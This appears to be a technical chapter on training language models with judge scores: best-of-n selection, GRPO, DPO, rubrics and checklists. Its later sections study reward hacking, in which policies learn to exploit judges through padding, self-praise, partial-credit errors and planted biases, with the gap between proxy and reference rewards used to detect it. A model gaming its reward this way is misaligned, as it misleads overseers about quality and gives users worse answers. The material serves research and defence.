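| Normal, with the same spread for every draft | Quality keeps rising, ever more slowly |
| Laplace (large errors are more common) | Quality rises to a plateau |
| Heavy-tailed (very large errors are fairly common) | Quality eventually falls back to that of a random draft |
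| Normal, but with the widest spread for poor drafts | Quality can fall below that of a random draft |

When large scoring errors are very rare, a draft with an extremely high score is probably of high quality too. When the errors are heavy-tailed, a single huge error is enough to explain such a score, so the score is almost no evidence of quality. If poor drafts have the most variable scores, they produce most of the extreme ones. In one simulation of this last case, quality fell when choosing among many drafts, even though the scorer's ranking accuracy was as high as 83%.

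Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate where the decline sets in for answers that are either right or wrong. Suppose the scores of right answers have mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and those of wrong answers have a lower mean μ₂ but a larger standard deviation σ₂. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring right one at roughly:

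n* = exp((μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²))

If right answers average 70 with a standard deviation of 10, and wrong ones average 60 with a standard deviation of 15, n* is about 7. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 12.5, n* is about 3,000. The formula only approximates the crossover, and it is so sensitive to the two standard deviations that a developer would need a lot of labelled data to use it.

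A bias towards a particular style can cause a decline even when the noise is normal. Suppose that one in ten of the drafts from the first table is padded. Plain drafts still have an average quality of 50 and padded ones average 40, but the judge scores padding so highly that a padded draft always beats a plain one. A random draft then averages 49. The winner averages about 50 with two to four drafts, because most sets contain no padded draft, and 45 with sixteen. With 64 drafts the average recovers slightly, to 46, because the judge can choose among several padded drafts.

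Choosing the highest-scoring draft seems to make results worse only uncommonly when the number of drafts is moderate. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model (a model trained to output scores), with 32 answers per prompt. In six combinations, answers in the top eighth of scores were worse than average, and all six involved the same set of coding problems. One reward model did best with two answers and lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy by 32. Three others made results worse from the second answer onward, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points by 32. All the tasks had checkable answers and none of the scorers was a prompted judge, so the rate of declines could be quite different for essays or advice.

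Prompted judges can show the same weakness. Zhou (2026) found in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that best-of-n selection, even without training, led a judge to accept more code and competition mathematics answers than were correct.

The most direct evidence for open-ended questions comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found that best-of-n selection by a judge improved answers to medical and scientific questions. This doesn't rule out a decline at larger n, because the selected answers can get worse after a peak and still be better than a single draft. The study's grader was also a language model, so selecting answers that fit a preference it shared with the judge would count as an improvement.

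Theory also suggests that the damage is limited. Choosing among n drafts can shift the policy's output only so far, because the policy wrote every draft without influence from the judge. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) concludes that best-of-n avoids severe collapse when the scores have moderately heavy tails. This is compatible with the results of Gui and colleagues, since falling back to the quality of a random draft wastes computation but is no worse than generating only one.

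A developer can check for a decline with a set of prompts that each have, for example, 32 drafts with reference labels. By drawing smaller groups from the 32, the developer can measure the average quality of the highest-scoring draft for every group size n up to 32. Gui and colleagues chose a limit on n from half of their data and tested it on the other half. Compared with always using 32 drafts, the limit raised accuracy by 0.85 percentage points on average, and by 9.2 points in the six combinations with bad top scores. The check does not cover larger n, because errors that affect one draft in a thousand will rarely appear among 32.

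## Training a model on judge scores

Training on judge scores changes the policy's weights so that it writes high-scoring drafts more often. Best-of-n selection doesn't change the policy, so it has to generate and score several drafts for every new question. Most of the studies below train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to DeepSeekMath, a project of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

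### From four scores to an update

For each prompt, GRPO works as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of drafts, often 8 or 16.
2. The judge scores each draft.
3. The software subtracts the group's mean score from each score.
4. It divides each result by the group's standard deviation, which gives the draft's advantage.
5. It adjusts the policy's weights to make drafts with a positive advantage more probable and drafts with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the advantage.

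advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy writes a fourth headache draft, D, which tells the user to take a colleague's migraine tablets. It deserves a 2, but the judge gives it a 3. The judge's four scores now have a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 1.80.

| Draft | True quality | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage | Advantage with perfect scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
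| A | 7 | 6 | +0.5 | +0.28 | +1.39 |
| B | 5 | 8 | +2.5 | +1.39 | +0.28 |
| C | 4 | 5 | −0.5 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| D | 2 | 3 | −2.5 | −1.39 | −1.39 |

The update correctly discourages D. But it pushes the policy towards the padded, falsely reassuring draft B five times as hard as towards A, whereas perfect scores would have done the reverse.

Every token in a draft gets the same advantage, so the update reinforces B's false reassurance as strongly as its sensible advice about water. The policy needs many groups to learn which parts matter, as some features appear in high-scoring drafts more consistently than others. Standard GRPO also limits each update by clipping large changes in probability, and it penalizes moving away from the starting model.

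### Severity and ties

A uniform change in the judge's severity doesn't affect the advantages. If the judge were two points harsher, the scores would be 4, 6, 3 and 1, and the mean would fall by the same amount, to 3.5. The division also cancels a uniform change in spread, so the advantages are the same whether the judge's scores run from 1 to 10 or from 0 to 1.

This works only if the same judge scores the whole group. Suppose a developer splits the scoring between two judges, and the one that scores A and B is two points harsher. The scores become 4, 6, 5 and 3. Draft A is now below the mean and C above it, so the update discourages A and encourages C.

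If all the drafts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calculates how often this happens on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates. With right-or-wrong marking, 44% of groups of eight answers would be all correct or all incorrect.

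Judges that rarely use most of their scale cause the same problem in open-ended tasks. On the 0–5 scale, for example, GPT-5-mini gave a 5 in 78.9% of cases. If each draft independently had that chance of getting a 5, every draft would get a 5 in 15% of groups of eight. The real share would probably be higher, because drafts for the same prompt tend to be similar in quality.

### Nearly equal drafts

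Dividing by the standard deviation causes a different problem when scores are close but not identical. Suppose four drafts are equally good, but noise gives them scores of 8, 8, 8 and 7. The standard deviation is only 0.43, so the last draft gets an advantage of −1.73, a larger penalty than draft D received for its dangerous advice. GRPO would assign the same advantages to scores of 10, 10, 10 and 1.

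Averaging repeated scores doesn't help when the drafts are equally good, because dividing by the standard deviation scales up whatever noise remains. Averaging can even turn exact ties, which are harmless, into tiny differences that produce full-sized updates. The usual GRPO formula, as in *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), adds a small constant to the standard deviation to prevent division by zero, but the constant is normally too small to shrink these updates.

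A small bias is more harmful than noise, which largely cancels out over many prompts. If a judge consistently adds 0.2 points for ornate wording, four otherwise equal drafts might average 7, 7, 7 and 7.2. Dividing by the standard deviation of these scores would give the ornate draft an advantage of +1.73. A preference too small to matter in most comparisons thus becomes a strong push toward ornate wording whenever the drafts are otherwise equal.

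A variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") leaves out the division. The draft whose score noise lowered to 7 then gets −0.75, compared with −2.5 for draft D. Another variant, DAPO, discards groups in which all the rewards are equal but keeps those in which they are nearly equal.

### How often an update has the right sign

An update has the right sign if it encourages a draft that is better than the group's average, or discourages one that is worse. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, derive the probability of this for a draft whose true quality is one standard deviation from the group mean:

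P(right sign) = Φ(√SNR / √(1 − 1/G))

Here G is the number of drafts, and SNR (signal-to-noise ratio) is the variance of true quality within the group divided by the variance of the judge's noise. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The factor 1 − 1/G appears because the group mean includes each draft's own error, so subtracting the mean removes a little of that error.

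The derivation is correct if the errors are independent and normally distributed. At an SNR of 1, where noise varies as much as quality does, a draft in a group of eight gets the right sign 86% of the time, compared with 78% at an SNR of 0.5.

Developers rarely know the SNR, but they can estimate r, the within-prompt correlation described in the previous section. If noise is the judge's only error, the formula becomes Φ(r / √(1 − r²)). Group size no longer appears because r also measures each score relative to the average for its prompt. The table uses three correlations from the previous section's best-of-four tests and adds a column for drafts closer to the mean.

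| Judge | Within-prompt correlation | Right sign, 1 standard deviation from mean | Right sign, 0.5 standard deviations from mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.27 | 61% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.42 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 84% | 69% |

Training may still work despite these low percentages. Wrong signs are most common for drafts near the mean, which get small updates. In this model, a draft's advantage averages about r times what a perfect judge would give it, so updates based on a judge with a correlation of 0.27 are still in the right direction on average, at about a quarter of the strength.

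Zheng, Yang and colleagues call their formula optimistic, partly because many drafts lie closer to the mean than it assumes and partly because real judges are biased. They also argue that errors shared by drafts for the same prompt make matters worse. That is doubtful, because an error that affects every draft equally cancels out when the software subtracts the mean, and only errors that affect some drafts more than others do harm.

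Their own test shows how such errors arise. At temperature 0, Gemini 3 Flash gave the same score each time it judged the same group travel plan. But changing only the order in which one plan discussed the travellers raised its score from 3.5 to 5.5 out of 10. In GRPO, drafts differ in wording and order, so score differences like this can determine which drafts the update makes more likely, and scoring the same draft again will not reveal them.

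### Correcting for known error rates

If the judge's error rates are known, a developer can try to remove their effect from the update. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, which first appeared in 2025, do this for rewards that are either 1 (right) or 0 (wrong). They replace each reward with:

corrected reward = (reward − a) / (1 − a − b)

In this formula, a is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and b is the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge in the first section accepted 30% of wrong answers and rejected 10% of right ones, so an accepted answer gets 1.17 and a rejected answer gets −0.50. Right answers then average 1 and wrong answers average 0, as they would with a perfect judge.

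This correction has no effect in ordinary GRPO, which cancels it by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either use Dr. GRPO or divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that error-free rewards would have.

Researchers estimated the error rates of existing reward models on the 20% of training problems for which they knew the right answers. Correcting for these errors during training with Dr. GRPO raised a small Llama model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 52.5% to 59.2%, the largest gain. On programming problems, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 percentage points.

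The researchers used one pair of error rates for all prompts, so in Dr. GRPO the correction multiplies every advantage by the same number, which was about 1.7 for the largest gain. This makes the reward stronger relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which alone may explain some of the improvement. A developer might get a similar result by weakening the penalty.

The method is also hard to apply to essays or advice. It assumes that every answer is either right or wrong, and that the judge errs at random, with one fixed error rate for right answers and another for wrong ones, whatever else the answer contains. If a judge favours ornate writing, its error rates change with the style of the answer, and a single pair of rates cannot correct for that.

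### Training on preference pairs

Judge scores can also train a policy through pairs of drafts. The developer generates at least two drafts for each prompt, labels the higher-scoring one "chosen" and the lower-scoring one "rejected", and trains the policy on these labels. The usual method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimises this loss for each pair:

loss = −log logistic(β × [log(P(chosen) / P₀(chosen)) − log(P(rejected) / P₀(rejected))])

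P is the probability that the policy being trained gives a draft, and P₀ is the probability that the starting model gives it. The logistic function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. β controls how close the policy stays to the starting model. The loss falls as the chosen draft becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

The loss uses only the order of the two scores, so a pair with scores of 8 and 3 has the same loss at the start of training as a pair with 8 and 7.9. If the judge becomes equally harsher or more lenient on every draft, training is therefore unaffected. Tied drafts don't form a pair. But if noise reverses the order of two drafts, the policy learns from a wrong label that counts as much as a correct one.

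Suppose the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Single scores then put two drafts in the wrong order 28% of the time if one is truly half a point better than the other, and 1% of the time if it is two points better. A developer can reduce wrong labels by averaging several scores for each draft or by dropping pairs with close scores.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), a study from Apple, used judge scores to choose pairs of answers for training. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote two answers to each user request, and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored them against a checklist written for that request. The judge scored each answer 25 times on each item, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the scores. Where a program could check an item, they averaged its result with the judge's score. They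 then combined the item scores by weight and kept the 40% of pairs with the widest gap on at least one item.

Scoring took 92 hours on a machine with eight GPUs. Using five scores per item reduced this to 40 hours and kept most of the benefit, although the gains on difficult constraints were less consistent.

Keeping only the pairs with the widest score gaps removes many labels that noise could reverse, but it does not remove bias. If a judge gives a padded draft three undeserved points, that draft is more likely to outscore a plain one by a wide margin, so filtering can disproportionately keep the pairs most affected by bias.

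Pairs made before training also become outdated. These DPO pairs all came from the starting model, so the judge never scored the kinds of text that the policy learned to write later. GRPO instead scores new drafts from the current policy at every step.

### A result checked by experts

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) had people compare a model trained on judge scores with the same model before training. The team, at Meta, used GRPO to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write research plans. Another model had extracted research goals and a ten-item rubric for each goal from published papers. The judge was a frozen copy of the starting model. It could still help the model being trained improve because it had the rubric and a reference solution, while that model had only the goal.

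The reward was the share of rubric items the plan met, minus a penalty if the plan was longer than 750 words or broke the required format. An item counted as met only if the judge found no violation of any of seven general guidelines, which included giving specific details and justifying choices.

Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared plans from the trained and starting models for 100 goals, with three experts per goal. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons. The trained model's plans scored an average of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the starting model's. When all three experts agreed, the trained model won 31 times and lost twice.

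| Question | Share of comparisons won by the trained model |
|---|---|
| Which plan better meets the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which is more thorough? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

The policy got better at what the rubric and judge rewarded, but its plans became more complicated. Goel and colleagues attribute the added complexity to the judge's poor assessment of cost and effort. The experts also rated predicted outcomes rather than experimental results.

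The human result applies only to the model from step 100 of training. The researchers chose that step partly because a stronger judge's scores later stopped tracking the training judge's. For medicine and other fields, three language models graded the plans, and their grades showed relative gains of 12–22%. Those gains are less certain, because when the same models made the experts' comparisons, their majority verdict agreed only moderately with the human one (a kappa of 0.30).

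### Plain ratings, rubrics and checklists

*Rubrics as Rewards* separates the effect of a rubric from the effect of other information. In one experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on another 1,000. All the methods in the table except imitation used GRPO.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
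| Judge's rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| The same rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rating with a rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rating with a human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Rating with a model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge either a reference answer or a rubric added about eight points over the plain rating, and giving it a rubric based on a reference answer added twelve. In the rows with a rubric, the judge read all the criteria and gave one overall rating. In the main experiments, this worked better than having it give a separate verdict on each criterion and adding them up with fixed weights.

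GPT-4o-mini was both the judge in training and the grader of these results, so some of the gain may reflect its preferences. Doctors wrote the test rubrics, which limits this problem but does not remove it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, rubric training scored up to 7% higher in relative terms than training on plain ratings. These questions have known answers, so that gain can't come from a preference shared by judge and grader, but it doesn't measure the quality of open-ended answers.

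The Apple study also found that a judge produced better training data with a checklist than without one. The comparison with reward models was less clear. The table shows some of the study's main measures.

| Test | Starting model | Judge, no checklist | Judge with checklist | Skywork reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 75.2 | 78.6 | 76.0 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 76.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 |
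| FollowBench | 71.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 | 69.5 |
| Arena-Hard, adjusted for style | 42.8 | 44.4 | 48.4 | 50.3 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 36.2 | 33.4 | 37.1 | 41.5 |

The checklist did best on the three tests of specific instructions, but the Skywork reward model did best on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, which are closer to ordinary chatbot use. The study's title is therefore too broad. The checklist's advantage is that it improved the starting model on all five tests. Programs check IFEval, but language models do most of the grading on the other four tests.

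Training on the judge's scores without a checklist mostly made the model worse, and one example shows a likely reason. When the task was to translate a sentence into Spanish, the judge gave 100 points each to a correct translation and a garbled mixture of languages. With a checklist, it gave the correct translation 95.2 and the garbled one 0.

A plain judge rating can work better as a training signal than a rubric or checklist. Zheng, Yang and colleagues at Alibaba used GRPO to train a model to plan trips for groups. Training on a plain rating raised the score for how well the plans served the group from 6.17 to 6.50, while a fixed rubric raised it to 6.31 and a checklist to 6.28. All three made the plans less fair to some travellers than the starting model's plans were. Scoring each traveller's satisfaction separately and combining the results with weights fixed in advance raised the group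 score to 7.07 and slightly improved fairness.

### Other reports and creative writing

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared Rubicon-Preview, a model trained on a large bank of rubrics, with the Qwen3 model it was trained from. Rubicon-Preview did better on several open-ended tests, especially a newer version of Arena-Hard, but worse on IFEval and IFBench, which test how well a model follows explicit instructions. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method.

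Reports from 2026 mostly describe further gains on automatic tests:

- Rao and Callison-Burch trained a small Qwen3 model on rubric scores for about 320 prompts. Its average score on 81 other prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795 while its answers became a third shorter, so length can't explain the gain. But they also used those 81 prompts to choose the best version of the model, which probably inflates the result.
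- Fu and colleagues had a model write criteria from five viewpoints, including those of a user, a subject expert and a teacher. Training on the combined rubric beat the best single-viewpoint rubric by 3.4 points on the hard part of HealthBench and by 1.7 on BiGGen Bench, a general test of open-ended answers.
- *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) uses a rubric's criteria to identify a policy's weaker skills and train them separately. This raised scores on scientific questions by up to 7.43 points over the starting model.

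The evidence is thinner for creative writing. *Open Rubric System* (2026) argues that scoring drafts separately makes it harder for a judge to tell them apart, and cites a 2025 method by Jia and colleagues that trains on writing tasks with pairwise judgments instead. Pairwise judgments produce fewer ties but do not make the judge's preferences more accurate. In the June 2026 test described earlier, judges matched human preferences on 51–64% of pairs of creative texts. A developer who used such verdicts as preference pairs would be training on labels that readers disagree with at least a third of the time.

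## When the score rises and the quality does not

Suppose a developer trains a policy on a judge's scores, and the average score rises from 6 to 8. The policy may be writing better drafts, or it may have learned to write drafts that the judge overrates. The developer can't tell which from the scores, because both changes raise them.

To find out, a developer needs two measures. The proxy reward is the score that training raises. The reference reward is a more trusted measure, such as ratings from people or stronger judges, and it plays no part in training. Reward hacking shows up as a proxy reward that rises while the reference reward stagnates or falls. Here is an invented example on a 10-point scale:

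| Training step | Proxy reward | Reference reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| 200 | 7.6 | 6.0 |
| 300 | 8.1 | 5.6 |

The one-point gap at step 0 isn't reward hacking, since the training judge may be more lenient. The two rewards rise together up to step 100, so most of the improvement is real. After step 200, the proxy reward keeps rising while the reference reward falls. A developer who watched only the proxy reward would release the model from step 300, although the one from step 200 is better.

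Scores can also rise without quality improving when no model is being trained. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a revision loop in which an empty change to an agent's prompt raised the agent's score because the wording suited the judge. A developer can also overfit the judge to a small set of cases. In the same study, a judge prompt tuned on 15 cases matched human labels 80% of the time, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54.

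### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the two rewards come apart. Human labels were too expensive, so a large reward model played the part of people. Its preferences served as training data for smaller reward models. The researchers then optimised policies against the small models and tracked the large one's score, which first rose and then fell. For best-of-n selection, the curve was:

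reference reward = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's output has moved from the starting model's, while α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly over-optimisation cancels it. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the reference reward would peak at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing among about 147 drafts. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the d inside the brackets.

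Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 drafts, then confirmed its prediction with up to 60,000. Normally distributed noise alone can't cause such a fall in quality, so the small reward models must have made systematic errors or, occasionally, very large random ones. A penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't raise the peak in these tests. It worked much like stopping training early, although other settings might give a different result.

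Training directly on preference pairs produces a similar curve, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's verdicts as the reference.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data to the picture. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to:

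√(the smaller of K and log M)

K is the KL divergence the developer allows, and M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation brings no gain and may do harm. By this formula, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about a quarter.

These formulas describe reward models trained on a known number of comparisons. A prompted judge has no equivalent of M, so a developer can't use the formulas to calculate when to stop. But training on a prompted judge's scores can produce the same rise and fall.

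### A weak judge and a strong judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues compared training with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 7B on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric.

The reference panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, none of which took part in training. They checked the same answers against the same rubrics, so any difference between the proxy and reference rewards came from the judges, not the rubrics.

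On answers from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of each. GPT-4o-mini's errors mostly favoured the policy. In science, it wrongly marked a criterion as met in 19.8% of its verdicts and wrongly marked one as unmet in 4.4%.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated an exploitation rate, which is the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge credits it now but did not at the previous check. Suppose a headache answer newly earns 3 points for saying when to see a doctor and 2 for suggesting something safe to try. If the whole panel rejects only the 3-point credit, the rate is 3/5, or 60%.

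| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini as the medical judge, the proxy reward rose until the end of training, but the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36 by step 450. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters received higher rewards from the panel, but their exploitation rates also rose by about 25 points.

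The policy was probably learning to write what GPT-4o-mini overrates. GPT-4o-mini's average score kept rising after the panel's had stopped, and random judging errors would roughly cancel out in an average. A rising exploitation rate alone would not show this, because random errors make up a larger share of the new credits once real improvement runs out, so the rate can rise even when the policy exploits nothing new.

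Results on HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, followed the same pattern. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, still above the untrained model. Mahmoud and colleagues report that it lost a quarter of its gain, but the loss calculated from their scores is about a fifth. The policy trained with the strong judge ended at 31.6%, close to its peak.

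The 15–21% rate for the strong medical judge, GPT-OSS-120B, is harder to interpret. In a separate test against medical experts' verdicts, the judge scored 80.2 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives met and unmet criteria equal weight, and the panel members scored 79.7 to 80.9. The panel was therefore not clearly better than the judge, and some of the credits the panel rejected were probably correct. The researchers call their rates lower bounds because a credit counts as wrong only if all three panel members reject it. That holds if the panel's verdicts are the standard, but doctors might reject fewer credits.

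### Three kinds of judge error

The four runs produced 53,447 credits that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence explanation of each error, and the researchers sorted the explanations into three groups. The headache examples are invented.

| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit for meeting part of a criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for water and regular breaks, and the answer mentions only water. |
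| Credit for something the answer doesn't state | 34.6% | The criterion asks for a reason to keep a headache diary, and the answer recommends one without giving a reason. |
| Credit for something related but different | 29.4% | The criterion asks for a warning about headaches that wake the user at night, and the answer gives general advice about sleep. |

All three errors let a policy earn points for mentioning a subject without meeting the criterion. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three errors were almost the same for both judges and barely changed during training.

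Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the similarity reflects a basic limitation of checking rubrics with language models. It may also come from the instructions given to GPT-5.4, which wrote every explanation. It was told to leave out the subject matter and name the requirement that the judge had failed to enforce, which could make quite different mistakes look alike.

### A stopping signal without a judge

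Running three frontier models at every check is expensive, so the researchers also tested a signal that comes from the policy's own probabilities. They call it the self-internalisation gap, and calculate it as follows:

1. Show the policy a prompt together with its rubric, and have it write ten answers.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to those answers when it can see the rubric.
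3. Calculate the same average for the same answers when the policy sees only the prompt.

gap = average without the rubric − average with the rubric

The gap is normally negative. If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3, so hiding the rubric makes a typical token about 74% as probable. As the policy learns to write text that meets the rubric without seeing it, the gap moves towards zero.

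Answers written with the rubric make a good target. The panel gave the untrained policy 0.75 when it could read the medical rubrics, about twice the best score that training with the weak judge achieved without them.

In each of the four runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. The gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak, whereas the training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run. But the practical benefit was small. Across three policy sizes with the weak medical judge, stopping where the gap was closest to zero lost at most 0.13 points of panel reward on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points when stopping where the training judge's score peaked.

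The gap also can't reveal a faulty rubric. It measures whether the policy writes as though it had been given the rubric, so the gap can keep improving even when following the rubric makes the answers worse. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap improved until the end of training, but the answers became worse by another measure.

### When the rubric leaves things out

For that run, the three panel models compared the trained policy's answers with the original model's on 500 prompts. When they used the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

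| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that an answer meets by including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer. Less than 9% was on being correct or avoiding something undesirable. A rubric's author can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer might mislead or ramble.

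During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. With a similar rubric for the headache question, a policy could gain points by mentioning posture, caffeine and screen glare and adding a disclaimer, and lose almost nothing if one of its additions were false.

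The longer answers contained more false claims, apparently because they made more claims overall. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more inclusion criteria tended to contain more errors, but the proportion of claims that were wrong hardly changed. These are correlations, so to show that the inclusion criteria caused the decline, researchers would have to change the rubric's weights and train again.

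HealthBench offers some support for the explanation. Its rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on correctness and avoidance, and the disagreement on HealthBench was much smaller. When judged without the rubric, the original model won 57% of the 718 prompts on which both methods produced a clear winner. But doctors wrote those rubrics, and the policy had not trained on them, so the weights may not be the only reason the disagreement was smaller.

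A better training judge made the fall in ratings smaller but did not prevent it. In a comparison of all four runs, the overall rating given without a rubric fell by 2.26 points in medicine with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

The 78.4% figure partly reflects the criteria given to the judges who worked without the rubric. Their instructions were to rate conciseness and relevance, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. A user who wants thorough coverage might prefer the trained policy more often than these judges did.

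No people compared the two models' answers, so we don't know whether readers would share the judges' preference. In Meta's study of research plans, experts found the trained model's plans less feasible but still preferred them overall. A decline in some qualities therefore doesn't always make an answer worse for its reader.

### Planting a bias in the judge

A real judge has many biases at once, which makes it hard to trace a policy's habits back to any one of them. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues, whose formula for a judge's score appeared in the first section, released CHERRL, a training environment in which the researchers choose the bias themselves:

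proxy reward = clean reward + 0.5 × bonus

The clean reward, an ordinary rubric score between 0 and 1, was the reference. The bonus was 1 if a second judge found a chosen feature in the answer, and 0 if not. The four features were particular words, a friendly closing, praise for the answer itself and a fixed three-part format. Both judges were Qwen3.5 27B, and the policy was the much smaller Qwen3 4B.

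Two of the paper's authors scored a sample of answers by hand, and their scores differed from the clean reward by 0.095 on average. The clean reward is therefore a reasonable reference, but it contains any biases Qwen3.5 27B already had.

The researchers trained one policy for each feature on each of two datasets, VerInstruct (instruction following) and HealthBench. They dated the start of hacking to the step at which the proxy reward had clearly diverged from the clean reward and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers. Six of the eight runs reached that point.

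| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Step at which hacking began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| HealthBench | Friendly closing | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |

The odds ratio covers the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A value above 1 means good answers contained the feature more often than other answers, and a value below 1 means they contained it less often. Within each dataset, hacking began earlier when the ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that if a feature tends to occur in good answers, training for quality also makes the feature more common, which gives the bonus more drafts to reinforce. The pattern is plausible, but it is not yet a firm rule because there were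 only six runs and several ratios were close to 1.

Once hacking began, it usually spread fast. In the HealthBench run that rewarded particular words, the feature's prevalence rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. The three-part format was the exception, taking about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%. It was also the hardest feature to write, as Qwen3 4B produced it only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with 95–100% for the other features. Doubling the bonus made hacking start earlier but did not make the format spread noticeably faster.

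No hacking appeared when the bonus rewarded friendly closings on VerInstruct or the three-part format on HealthBench. The researchers think these features were too rare in those settings for the policy to discover. GRPO would then have little to reinforce. For example, if one draft in a thousand has the feature, fewer than 1% of groups of eight drafts contain it. Longer training might still have led to hacking, so a run without hacking doesn't prove that the judge is unbiased.

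The damage from a planted bias depended on which feature it rewarded. Training without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. The score still rose slightly when the bias rewarded particular words (to 44.4) or friendly closings (to 43.2), but it fell to 36.1 when the bias rewarded self-praise.

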